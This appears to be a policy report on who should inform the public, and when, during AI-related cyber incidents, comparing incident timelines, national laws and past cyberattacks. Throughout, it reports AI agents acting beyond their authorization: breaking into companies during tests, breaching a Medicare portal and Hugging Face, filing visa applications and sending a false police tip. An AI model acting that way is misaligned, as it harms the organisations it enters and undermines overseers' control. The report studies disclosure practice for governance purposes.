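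Google had a similar delay, taking nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. It did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But it was Transluce, an independent research laboratory, that recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents thought to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

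### How long each step took

The last column gives three intervals in days, from the start of the event to the developer's discovery, from discovery to the notice to the victim, and from that notice to the first public statement that named the developer. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited above.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure | Days |
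|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Mid-September 2025 | – | – | – | November 2025, by Anthropic | About two months in all |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 + 0 + 1 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | About 23 September, by the prime minister | 54 + 29 + 13 |
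| Anthropic's three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | – | 30 July, by Anthropic | 85 to 114 + 3 + 3 |
| US visa applications | May to August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October, by the press and the State Department | 4 to 5 months + 1 to 2 weeks + 1 |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October, by the police | 72 + 9 + 2 |
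| South Korean banks | 2026 | – | – | – | 2026, by CrowdStrike | – |

In every case where the dates are known, the longest part of the delay came before the developer knew anything. That part took 9 of the 10 days in the Hugging Face case, 72 of 83 in Philadelphia and 54 of 96 in Australia. According to Hoefer, the Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but the dates give 81 days. An agreement about public statements could not have shortened the wait before the developer knew, because nobody had anything to state.

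Publicity shortened the delay. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI spoke publicly about the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that followed the same incident. This is a reason to be careful with joint approval, because if OpenAI had needed several parties to approve its statement of 21 July, the victims in Anthropic's case might also have heard later.

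### What a prior agreement would have changed

Of these cases, Australia's gives the strongest support for joint information centres between AI companies and governments. But an agreement that named a contact in each government and set a deadline for notice would have dealt with both the 29 days of silence and the email to a public inbox, without a centre. It might also have brought the intelligence agency in before 15 September. OpenAI has since changed its practice, and Kwon told the committee that it had alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. That is one case, on the company's own account, but it suggests that the remedy can be simple.

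An agreement could also have delayed disclosure. McDonald wanted OpenAI to say nothing without the government's consent. Services Australia had taken the portal offline on 15 September, so the flaw was out of reach, but the public wasn't told until about eight days later. A rule of mutual consent would have let either side extend that delay. Hugging Face needed nobody's consent and told its users within three days of the attack's end, before it knew who was responsible. Its advice to replace access tokens was right whoever the attacker was.

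Anthropic and the State Department could have avoided some of the confusion in October by agreeing on a single fact sheet, which would have settled the year of the visa applications and whether the practice form was connected to them. The errors did little harm, however. In Philadelphia, separate statements were useful because they let the police complain about the delay, and a joint release would probably have left the complaint out.

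No arrangement for clearing statements would have helped with the German wiki or with Google's test, where the company chose to say nothing until a reporter called. Only a duty to disclose could have helped, and only if someone outside the company could find out when it was broken. Another signatory could not have corrected OpenAI's "pre-release model" or Anthropic's first diagnosis, because only the developers had the records. OpenAI could have promised dates for its updates, as an emergency centre does, which might have eased some of the pressure it faced in late July.

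OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and opening a joint centre for each of them would make no sense. Most of the incidents did limited damage, and hardly any required the general public to act. They are therefore a fair test of how companies notify people but a poor test of joint centres, which exist for emergencies like the water attacks of August. The sample is also biased because it contains only disclosed incidents. The South Korean thefts, which involved two banks, tens of thousands of customers and models from several developers, may come closest to needing a centre, but the public account doesn't include the dates needed to judge how anyone handled them.

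## What do current AI plans and rules say about public communication?

Most plans and laws for AI incidents set out which authority a company should notify, and under some it should also warn the victims. Few cover communication with the public. General emergency laws are clearest about who speaks to the public, but governments did not write them with AI developers in mind.

### What American agencies have rehearsed and planned

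The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, rehearsed an AI incident in June 2024. CISA said that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the published scenario covered AI-assisted phishing and attackers tricking an employee into downloading a malicious AI model.

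A second exercise followed, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives for the pair: to explore information sharing, examine how companies respond, find weaknesses in response plans, and assess what governments and industry need from one another. None of them covers what to tell the public. With only four hours, it made sense to start with the technical response, but the same scenario would also have been useful to press officers, because someone would have had to decide whether to confirm that AI had written the phishing emails.

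The second exercise tested a draft playbook, which CISA published in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how companies can voluntarily tell the government and one another about attacks on AI systems. Companies can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to limit who may see what they share. This encourages them to share more, but a CISA spokesperson may therefore know which model an attacker used and be unable to name it publicly.

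The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a broader approach, recommending that AI be added to "existing incident response doctrine" in the public and private sectors. FEMA's rules on joint information centres are part of that doctrine, so the recommendation could have covered public messages. But the Plan gave the lead to NIST, which specialises in technical standards, and the work has so far focused on those.

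NIST's next steps are mostly revisions to its cybersecurity guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. The second part would matter more for a large attack, since a criminal can misuse a model that is working as designed. NIST also plans a standing community of interest, which could hold tabletop exercises. Inviting a few public information officers to those exercises would take little effort.

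The Action Plan also called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Companies in sectors such as banking and electricity already use such centres to exchange technical warnings about threats, usually in confidence. This would be the first one for a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and it would probably brief the government so that agencies could alert businesses quickly. When Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan for the centre to reporters, a draft memo was still under review and there was no timeline. Unlike a joint information centre, an information sharing centre has nobody whose task is to talk to residents.

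Another of Andersen's projects may matter more for access. CISA is replacing the council through which the government has consulted infrastructure companies since 2006, and he wants the new framework to include operators who had no clear place in the old one. If it also included AI developers, federal communicators would at least have a reason to keep the developers' contact details.

### Ten practices for the companies that train agents

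*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on 16 October 2026, comes closer to the subject than any of these. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little supervision. The last three are "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly".

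Under Practice 8, a company should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their technical responders, according to National Law Review. Services Australia would have received a record of what OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal under this practice. That record would be the best basis for a joint statement, because the developer and the victim would work from the same facts. However, the practice covers sharing with technical responders, so a press officer would see the transcript only if a colleague passed it on.

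Under practice 9, a company first meets its legal duties to report, and can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to two specialist offices, one at NIST and one at the NSA. National Law Review adds that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Journalists would ask the same questions, so the government's best explanation of an incident may come from a report that wasn't written for the public.

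Accounts of practice 10 differ on when companies should inform the public. National Law Review describes it as sharing information publicly "when and where required", within the applicable deadlines. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it as telling the public where appropriate and as early as feasible. The Russian technology site iXBT also gives the second version and adds that companies should publish the measures they took and the lessons other developers could use. Under the first version, a company with no legal duty to inform the public could stay silent and still follow the practice. The second is more demanding but lets the company decide what is appropriate.

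The agencies have also left open how serious an incident must be before any of this applies. Practice 2 tells companies to set up severity scores and run drills that include reporting, but the document lists the scores as an area for future work. A company could therefore score an event as minor when the victim would call it serious. Even within the Australian government, people disagreed about how much the Medicare breach mattered.

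### Deliberate attacks fall outside the definition

The practices cover only control incidents, in which an agent acts without instructions. A footnote excludes the actions of a deliberately backdoored model and actions that result from an attacker's hidden prompt. The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign and the Mexican thefts also fall outside the definition because people were running both. An outbreak that began with a person asking a model for help would be excluded too.

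The Monterrey case is borderline under the definition. Someone could argue that nobody had directed Claude to pick out the water system, but the definition also requires the agent to breach limits that its operator imposed. If the operator was the intruder, he had imposed no limit that would have protected a water utility. The argument is stronger if the operator was Anthropic, although the intruder was still directing the campaign. Lawyers could take weeks to settle this, but residents would need an answer about their water on the first day.

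The exclusion is reasonable for a document about training and testing, because agencies already have procedures for attackers and a definition that covered every crime committed with a chatbot would be too broad to be useful. But the large emergencies for which governments open joint information centres are more likely to involve an attacker, and the most detailed federal advice on telling the public about an AI incident does not apply in those cases.

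TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out that the NIST document was also not written for victims, since the organisations harmed in 2026 were not training or testing agents. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number of cases at over 80, also by his own tally. Mitiga has a commercial interest in raising concern about victims, but he is right about the document's intended readers.

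He also notes that many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after some 12 weeks, so a victim with that policy would have had about a week to save the first day's records. Once those records are gone, the victim can only repeat the developer's account in public or decline to comment. He advises potential victims to make sure that AI companies can find the right contact, to write notification terms into contracts with the companies that supply their agents, and to report any intrusion themselves. The last is the most useful because it gives the authorities an account that does not come from the developer.

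### The Accord and the task force

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, mainly about governing themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". So far the accord has affected public communication indirectly, as officials now cite it when they tell companies to acknowledge their incidents.

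Those officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force's leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but had not said how many days count as a delay.

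Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Two days later, however, Clayton cited Anthropic's visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reports. He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected.

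Clayton explained the work partly by saying that Americans "want to know" that the government is watching the companies. But in the reported plans, companies give information to the government, and nobody has described a step for passing it on to the public. The task force already speaks publicly about individual cases, as it did in its October warning. If it continues to do so while receiving confidential reports through Michael's system, it will become the main public voice on AI incidents without anyone having assigned it that job. It could also contradict the agency whose systems the agent entered, as it nearly did over the visa applications.

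The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These subjects cover the two kinds of emergency that would most need a joint centre, so the report would be a good place to name a lead communicator for each.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

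California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Cal OES is a good choice to receive the reports because it manages disasters and its staff know how joint information centres work.

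The Act does not require Cal OES to tell the public what it learns in time to be of use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so residents would have no right to see them and would depend on an official choosing to speak. The office may send the reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary with the incidents anonymised and combined. There is a reason for the secrecy, since a report could describe a weakness that attackers might use.

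The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out a lot. Much of it depends on "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack directed by a person could therefore do that much damage and still fall outside this part of the definition. Other parts cover deaths or injuries after the theft of a model, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

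One provision of the Act does govern what companies say in public. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. First statements are often wrong, and this exception lets a company say early on what it believes and correct itself later. Without it, lawyers would have good reason to keep the company silent until its investigation ended.

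New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. If a similar deadline had run from 12 August 2026, the latest date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, almost four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in New York, which could have done nothing about a portal in Australia except pass on the message. A reporting deadline helps the victim only if the authority that receives the report has a duty to forward it.

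Congress is considering several bills. Two date from 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, risk management and independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

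Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, worries that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. This is a good argument for protecting companies that report early to an authority, but a weaker one for keeping the public uninformed, because OpenAI's public statement in July led Anthropic to search its own records. A law could reduce the penalty for early reports and still require publication once the danger has passed.

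Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which a company may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Recalls are also a useful comparison for joint statements, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission normally agrees the wording of a recall notice with the company, and both publish it. If they cannot agree, the Commission can issue its own warning, as it did in April 2021 about a Peloton treadmill after the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, then joined a recall less than three weeks later and apologised. A government that relies on a joint statement needs the same power to act alone. The Commission also had its own evidence, including reports of injuries, whereas an AI regulator often would not.

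### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of incident-reporting duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, in most cases within 15 days, but within ten days of a death and two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives them similar deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

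European law defines an incident by the harm that results, directly or indirectly, whether or not anyone instructed the system. An attack on a power grid by criminals using a model could therefore qualify, though the American practices would exclude it. The developer still has to report only to the authority. Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to join a national government's press operation, and the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential business information. If an attack affected Germany and Poland, each government would run its own communications while the AI Office held the developer's report.

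The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. But its general emergency law is clearer than most AI-specific rules about who should speak to the public. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the police, fire services, local councils, health bodies and certain other responders to maintain arrangements to warn and advise the public. Under the Act's regulations, responders with overlapping duties are expected to agree beforehand who will lead. A second group, including energy, water, transport and telephone companies, must cooperate and share information. AI developers belong to neither group. Adding them to the second would oblige them to share information without making them spokespeople, though ministers would have to decide which companies to include.

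China gives the government the leading role. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, requires governments and their departments to publish information about emergencies promptly and forbids anyone to fabricate or knowingly spread false information about them. This makes it clear who should inform the public, but the accuracy of the information then depends on the government. A developer whose logs contradict the official account would be in a difficult position, because publishing them could look like spreading false information.

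Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. The paper proposes using frontier safety policies in these two phases. Under such policies, developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan safeguards for each level of risk. These policies could help a government learn early that a model is dangerous. To help with a public warning, they would also need to cover matters such as who at the company confirms that its model was involved, and to whom.

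### Messages between governments

An attack that crosses borders may produce two official accounts of what happened. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds". No international body has an obvious claim to either job for a cyberattack.

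The United States and China took a first step in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This small difference shows that the two governments did not agree on a common text even for good news.

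Such a channel could still do a lot to prevent bad public statements. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital, US officials could ask Beijing whether anyone had directed it before they called it an attack by China. But to use the reply in public, they would need an understanding about what each side may quote. Otherwise a spokesperson might learn that the intrusion was an accident and have to keep saying its origin was unknown.

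### What companies plan for themselves

Companies' own plans were limited in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' policies and found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Under its safety framework, Google did aim to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. That notice would concern the model's abilities, and it might come long before anyone was harmed, or not at all. Another developer told the Institute that its response plans had escalation thresholds, staff on call, and coordination among research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Including communications staff helps because they will know the facts before reporters call, but these arrangements are within one company.

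Participants in a 2025 meeting in Athens were sceptical about plans in general. The meeting's report (The Future Society, 2026) includes the findings that "response capacity exists on paper only" and that it is hard to give companies effective incentives to disclose incidents. The OpenAI case supports the first finding, because responders let the tests continue after the June alert, and there would have been nothing to announce even with a perfect press plan.

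To word their statements, companies could start with general guidance that CISA and the FBI issued for technology providers after outages. According to ClearanceJobs, it advises them to prepare a factual summary for audiences they have identified in advance and to avoid spin. An AI developer could follow all of this on its own, but it would still need a victim's agreement before naming them, which is easier to obtain in advance.

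### Duties compared

The table sets the main instruments against four duties. "None" means that the instrument places no specific duty of that kind on anyone.

| Instrument | Report to government | Warn victims | Inform the public | Coordinate messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook, 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary sharing with partners | None for companies | Technical information only |
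| Key practices, October 2026 | Legal duties first, then voluntary reports | Voluntary | Voluntary, where appropriate | Shared timelines and transcripts |
| Super Intelligence Force | System in preparation, possibly mandatory | Officials demand it, but have made no rule | Not in the reported plans | Not in the reported plans |
| California's Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None | Annual anonymised summary by the state | None |
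| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | None | Annual report by the state | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Usually 2 to 15 days | None | None | None |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | None for AI developers | Public responders | Public responders | Responders agree on a lead |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Required | Government | Government | Government leads |

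## Who speaks during a large AI-enabled cyberattack?

In the United States, the organisation under attack normally speaks first. Under President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive* (PPD-41, 2016), federal responders "generally will defer to affected entities" in telling the public. If a significant government interest calls for a federal statement, they coordinate it with the victim as far as possible.

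The rule makes victims more willing to call the FBI because they don't have to fear that it will publicize the attack. But the rule works best when the victim knows what happened, and the Monterrey water utility had not noticed the attack.

### Who does what in Washington

PPD-41 divides the federal response by task. The FBI leads the work of finding and stopping the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the work of helping victims repair their systems and looking for others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. A private victim deals with its own customers, staff and press, usually without government involvement.

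In a serious attack, these agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with the agency responsible for the affected sector. The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the Environmental Protection Agency responsible for water and the Treasury for banking. States and companies may also join the group. As in a unified command, each agency keeps its own powers. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this as a weakness because CISA coordinates the national response without clear authority to direct anyone else.

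Whether a group forms depends partly on the severity scale that CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* adopted in 2016. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) gives the scale's colours.

| Level | Effect on safety, security or the economy | Federal coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | None, or nobody has confirmed the incident | None |
| 1, green | Unlikely | Routine help |
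| 2, yellow | Possible | Routine help |
| 3, orange | Likely and demonstrable | "Significant" incident: a group may form |
| 4, red | Likely and significant | As for level 3 |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to lives, government or wide-scale infrastructure | As for level 3 |

At level 3, senior White House officials can order a group, or two agencies can ask for one. A group is required only if the victim runs infrastructure whose failure the homeland security secretary has judged potentially catastrophic for a region or the country. A small town's waterworks would probably not qualify. Officials could have placed the August 2026 attacks on water systems at level 2 or level 3, depending on how they read "likely".

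### What the plans provide for public messages

The "Unified Public Communications" section of PPD-41 is one sentence, which requires two departments to maintain a fact sheet on how to contact them. Under its annex, a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group sets the communications strategy where necessary, and the coordination group keeps messages to victims and the public consistent. Under the 2016 plan, the coordination group can, but need not, appoint a public information officer or staff a joint information centre from the responding organisations. The plan does not specify who would approve a statement.

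CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, would apply the plan from level 2 upwards. Under its paragraph on messaging, agencies and relevant companies would "seek to align messaging as appropriate". The paragraph doesn't mention an information officer or a centre. CISA (2023) planned to publish the final version by the end of 2024. Comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, but no final version seems to have followed. Matthews still describes the 2016 plan as the framework and the update as a draft.

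These plans cover only the cyber side of an attack. If intruders also stop a water utility's pumps, the coordination group has to combine with whoever is managing the physical damage under FEMA's system. A county's joint information centre might tell residents not to drink the water while the cyber group in Washington advises other utilities. The county's press officer needs a direct line to the cyber group, because reporters will ask whether the water will be safe tomorrow, and the answer depends on whether the intruders are still inside the controllers.

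The White House's Super Intelligence Force would be another speaker. Its head, Jay Clayton, already has a seat in any coordination group through his intelligence office. It would be simplest for the task force to speak through the group, but PPD-41 is ten years older than the task force, and nobody has announced how the two relate.

### SolarWinds: agencies speaking together

The best example of joint messages under PPD-41 comes from the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program that SolarWinds sold to businesses and governments. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, described the method on 13 December 2020. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that they had formed a coordination group, confirmed that the campaign had reached federal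 networks and explained what each agency was doing. They did not name a culprit or say how many victims there were.

The same agencies and the National Security Agency signed a second statement on 5 January 2021. They attributed "most or all" of the intrusions to an actor "likely Russian in origin" and said they believed "at this time" that the aim was to gather intelligence. They said about 18,000 Orion customers had been exposed, but the intruders had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number, which so far included fewer than ten federal agencies.

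The hedges helped the agencies. Writing "likely" let them speak three months before the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, in April. "So far" left room for a higher count, although a White House official's figure in February was nine agencies. The joint statement also gave the public the investigators' view after politicians had disagreed. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had blamed Russia on 18 December, and President Trump suggested the next day that it might have been China. The January statement mentioned neither remark.

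SolarWinds signed neither statement, though the attack came through its product, but the figure of 18,000 matched an estimate the company had already given investors. The case is a good precedent for an AI developer, whose product may also be used to attack others. The comparison is limited, though, because investigators could examine the networks of SolarWinds' customers without relying on the company's records.

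### Colonial Pipeline: the victim first

Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its network on 7 May 2021. The company, which estimated that its pipeline carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, shut the line as a precaution and announced the attack the same day. On 10 May the FBI confirmed that the DarkSide ransomware was responsible. On 11 May the FBI and CISA published advice for other companies, and the pipeline restarted the next day. The White House had put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response.

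Motorists mainly wanted to know when petrol would be available again, and only Colonial could tell them. On 10 May the company said it hoped to restore most of its service by the end of the week. Drivers still bought in panic, so even a good statement from the right speaker may not prevent panic buying. The energy secretary compared the hoarding to the run on toilet paper during the pandemic, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned people not to fill plastic bags with petrol.

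The company was less open about the ransom. It had paid $4.4 million soon after the attack, but its chief executive confirmed this only on 19 May, after contradictory press reports. Colonial also left out CISA, the agency that warns other potential victims. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted his agency, which heard of the attack from the FBI. An AI developer could likewise give useful information about the state of its own service but say little about its mistakes.

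### Europe and the United Kingdom

European governments mostly make their own public announcements. In June 2025 the EU's member states adopted a blueprint for cyber crises, which is a non-binding recommendation. National technical teams work through a separate network, while EU-CyCLONe, a liaison network of national crisis authorities, coordinates the wider response and advises political leaders. EU-CyCLONe deals with incidents that overwhelm one country or seriously affect at least two, and officials can use it to compare planned announcements.

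The EU's binding cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, gives authorities more power to inform the public. If the public needs to know about a significant incident, a national authority may announce it, or order the affected organisation to do so, after consulting that organisation. Because the authority only has to consult the organisation, rather than defer to it as under PPD-41, it could have overruled a water company that stayed silent. The directive covers operators in listed sectors, such as water, energy and cloud computing. An AI developer would fall under it only if part of its business were in one of those sectors.

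In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice routinely as well as in emergencies, so reporters already know whom to call. In a "category 1" attack, a national emergency, ministers take the strategic lead, the NCSC coordinates the response and the police investigate. These national roles are clear, but local hospitals lacked that clarity when the WannaCry ransomware struck in May 2017. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but had not tested it locally, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead.

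Severity numbers could cause confusion in a joint call. Category 1 is the most severe on Britain's scale, while level 1 is minor on the American cyber scale. Level 1 is also the highest on FEMA's activation scale, so an American cyber incident at level 5 matches a FEMA activation at level 1. Press officers should describe an incident's severity in words.

### Where an AI developer would fit

The general plans have no category for a company whose product helped the attacker. The closest is "ICT enablers" in CISA's 2016 plan, the information and communications technology companies on which the rest of the internet depends. The coordination group may bring them in. Any company that joins must have significant responsibility or capability in the response and send someone who can commit its resources. A developer that can close the attacker's accounts and search its logs for other targets would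 probably qualify as a responder, but the plan does not specify what it may tell the public.

The FBI could say which model the attacker used, and CISA could describe the weaknesses the model found, but only the developer is responsible for addressing whether the model's safeguards failed. Until an agency is assigned to check, public statements about the safeguards should name the developer as their source.

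CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Department of Homeland Security the natural leader of preparations for AI emergencies and suggests the Frontier Model Forum as a contact point for national security agencies. A single contact point would help in the first hour of an attack. But some large developers, such as xAI, are not members of the Forum, and each company would still have to confirm its own involvement.

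The most modest way a developer could contribute is as a technical source, giving its evidence to the FBI and CISA and letting them decide what to publish. This suits most attacks by criminals or spies, because the developer cannot know how an announcement would affect an investigation. The agencies should write "according to the company's records" when they have not checked one of the developer's claims.

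The developer could also co-sign a public statement with the government. This is worth the extra clearance when people can use information from the developer's records to decide what to do, for example if the attacker's prompts name forty other utilities. The signature should cover only the facts the developer can vouch for. A company has no basis for endorsing a claim that a foreign government ordered the attack, and its rivals would be reluctant to sign a statement about a competitor's model.

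Finally, the developer could speak separately about its own service. CrowdStrike did this in July 2024, when its faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and its chief executive said publicly that the cause was not a cyberattack. Airports and hospitals needed to hear that, and the company was best placed to know. Separate statements can still be coordinated. In May 2023, Microsoft and a group of US and allied agencies each published their own account of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group inside American infrastructure, on the same day and without contradicting each other.

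| Incident | Developer's best role | Main public speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or spies use a hosted model | Technical source | Victim on its services, FBI on the attackers |
| The developer's logs reveal other targets | Co-signatory of the warning | CISA |
| An agent attacks without instructions | Separate speaker, on the same day as the victim | Victim on the damage, developer on the cause |
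| Someone steals or tampers with a model | Separate speaker, as the victim | Developer, with CISA for affected customers |
| Attackers run a downloaded model | Technical adviser at most | Victim and agencies |

The hardest case is an attack by an AI agent that no one instructed to attack. The developer is then the source of the attack and also holds the evidence. If it only gave technical information to the agencies in private, it could avoid answering publicly for the attack. It should have to speak in its own name, but the victim and the government should remain free to contradict it.

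### When the phones, power or internet are down

Attackers can also disrupt the response. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian utilities and slowed repairs by jamming the utilities' telephone lines (Sonecon, *DHS urged to update preparations for multiple cyberattacks*, 2022, a repost of an older EnergyWire story). During WannaCry, many British hospitals lost email or switched it off as a precaution, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

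A large cyberattack may disable the networks that a virtual joint information centre depends on. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre for the coordination group, with staff from CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments. The list doesn't include press officers or AI companies. Developers could name someone near Washington who can go to the centre in person and has the authority to confirm facts. Even if email works, intruders may be reading it, as they did at the Treasury during the SolarWinds campaign, so agencies and developers should share drafts of public statements another way.

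CISA has promised to extend priority telephone services to 5G, 6G and commercial satellites, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). That would keep officials connected to one another. Officials can reach residents without internet access by sending emergency alerts from mobile phone masts. These alerts get through even when the network is congested, but not if the masts have lost power, in which case the fallback is battery and car radios. FEMA has equipped 77 radio stations with backup generators and transmitters, and together these stations reach about nine in ten Americans.

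People must be able to act on the message without opening a link. American phone alerts allow 360 characters, which is enough for this: "Power is out across Mill County and many phones do not work. Do not drink tap water; fire stations have bottled water. For an ambulance, go to the nearest fire station. We do not know the cause. Next update at 18:00 on 740 AM radio and at every fire station." A standard notice to boil water would not help people with electric cookers while the power is out. The message does not mention AI because whether AI was involved makes no difference to what people should do that evening.

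### Warning small utilities and banks

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve 3,300 people or fewer. A small utility may have only one operator, who also reads the meters and does not take part in federal conference calls. Under the 2024 draft, CISA, the FBI and other agencies would publish technical advice, and software vendors, security firms and the sectors' information sharing centres would pass it on. Some of those centres have lost funding and now charge membership fees, according to CSIS, so the smallest organisations are the most likely to miss a warning.

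Banks are easier to reach than water utilities. Every insured bank has a regulator with a current contact there, and many small banks rent their core software from a few suppliers that can fix it centrally. For water, the nearest equivalent to a bank regulator is the state drinking-water agency, which supervises each system and knows who runs it. CISA also has advisers in ten regional offices, but Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts, so it would be unwise to count on those advisers to call thousands of utilities in a day.

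The warning should begin with the make of the controller and the setting to check, because an operator working alone will stop reading early. An AI developer can help most by narrowing the list of utilities to contact. If its logs show which network addresses an attacker asked a model to scan, the FBI or CISA can phone the utilities that use those addresses and send the rest a bulletin. Both agencies are already responsible for notifying victims who do not know that intruders are in their networks.

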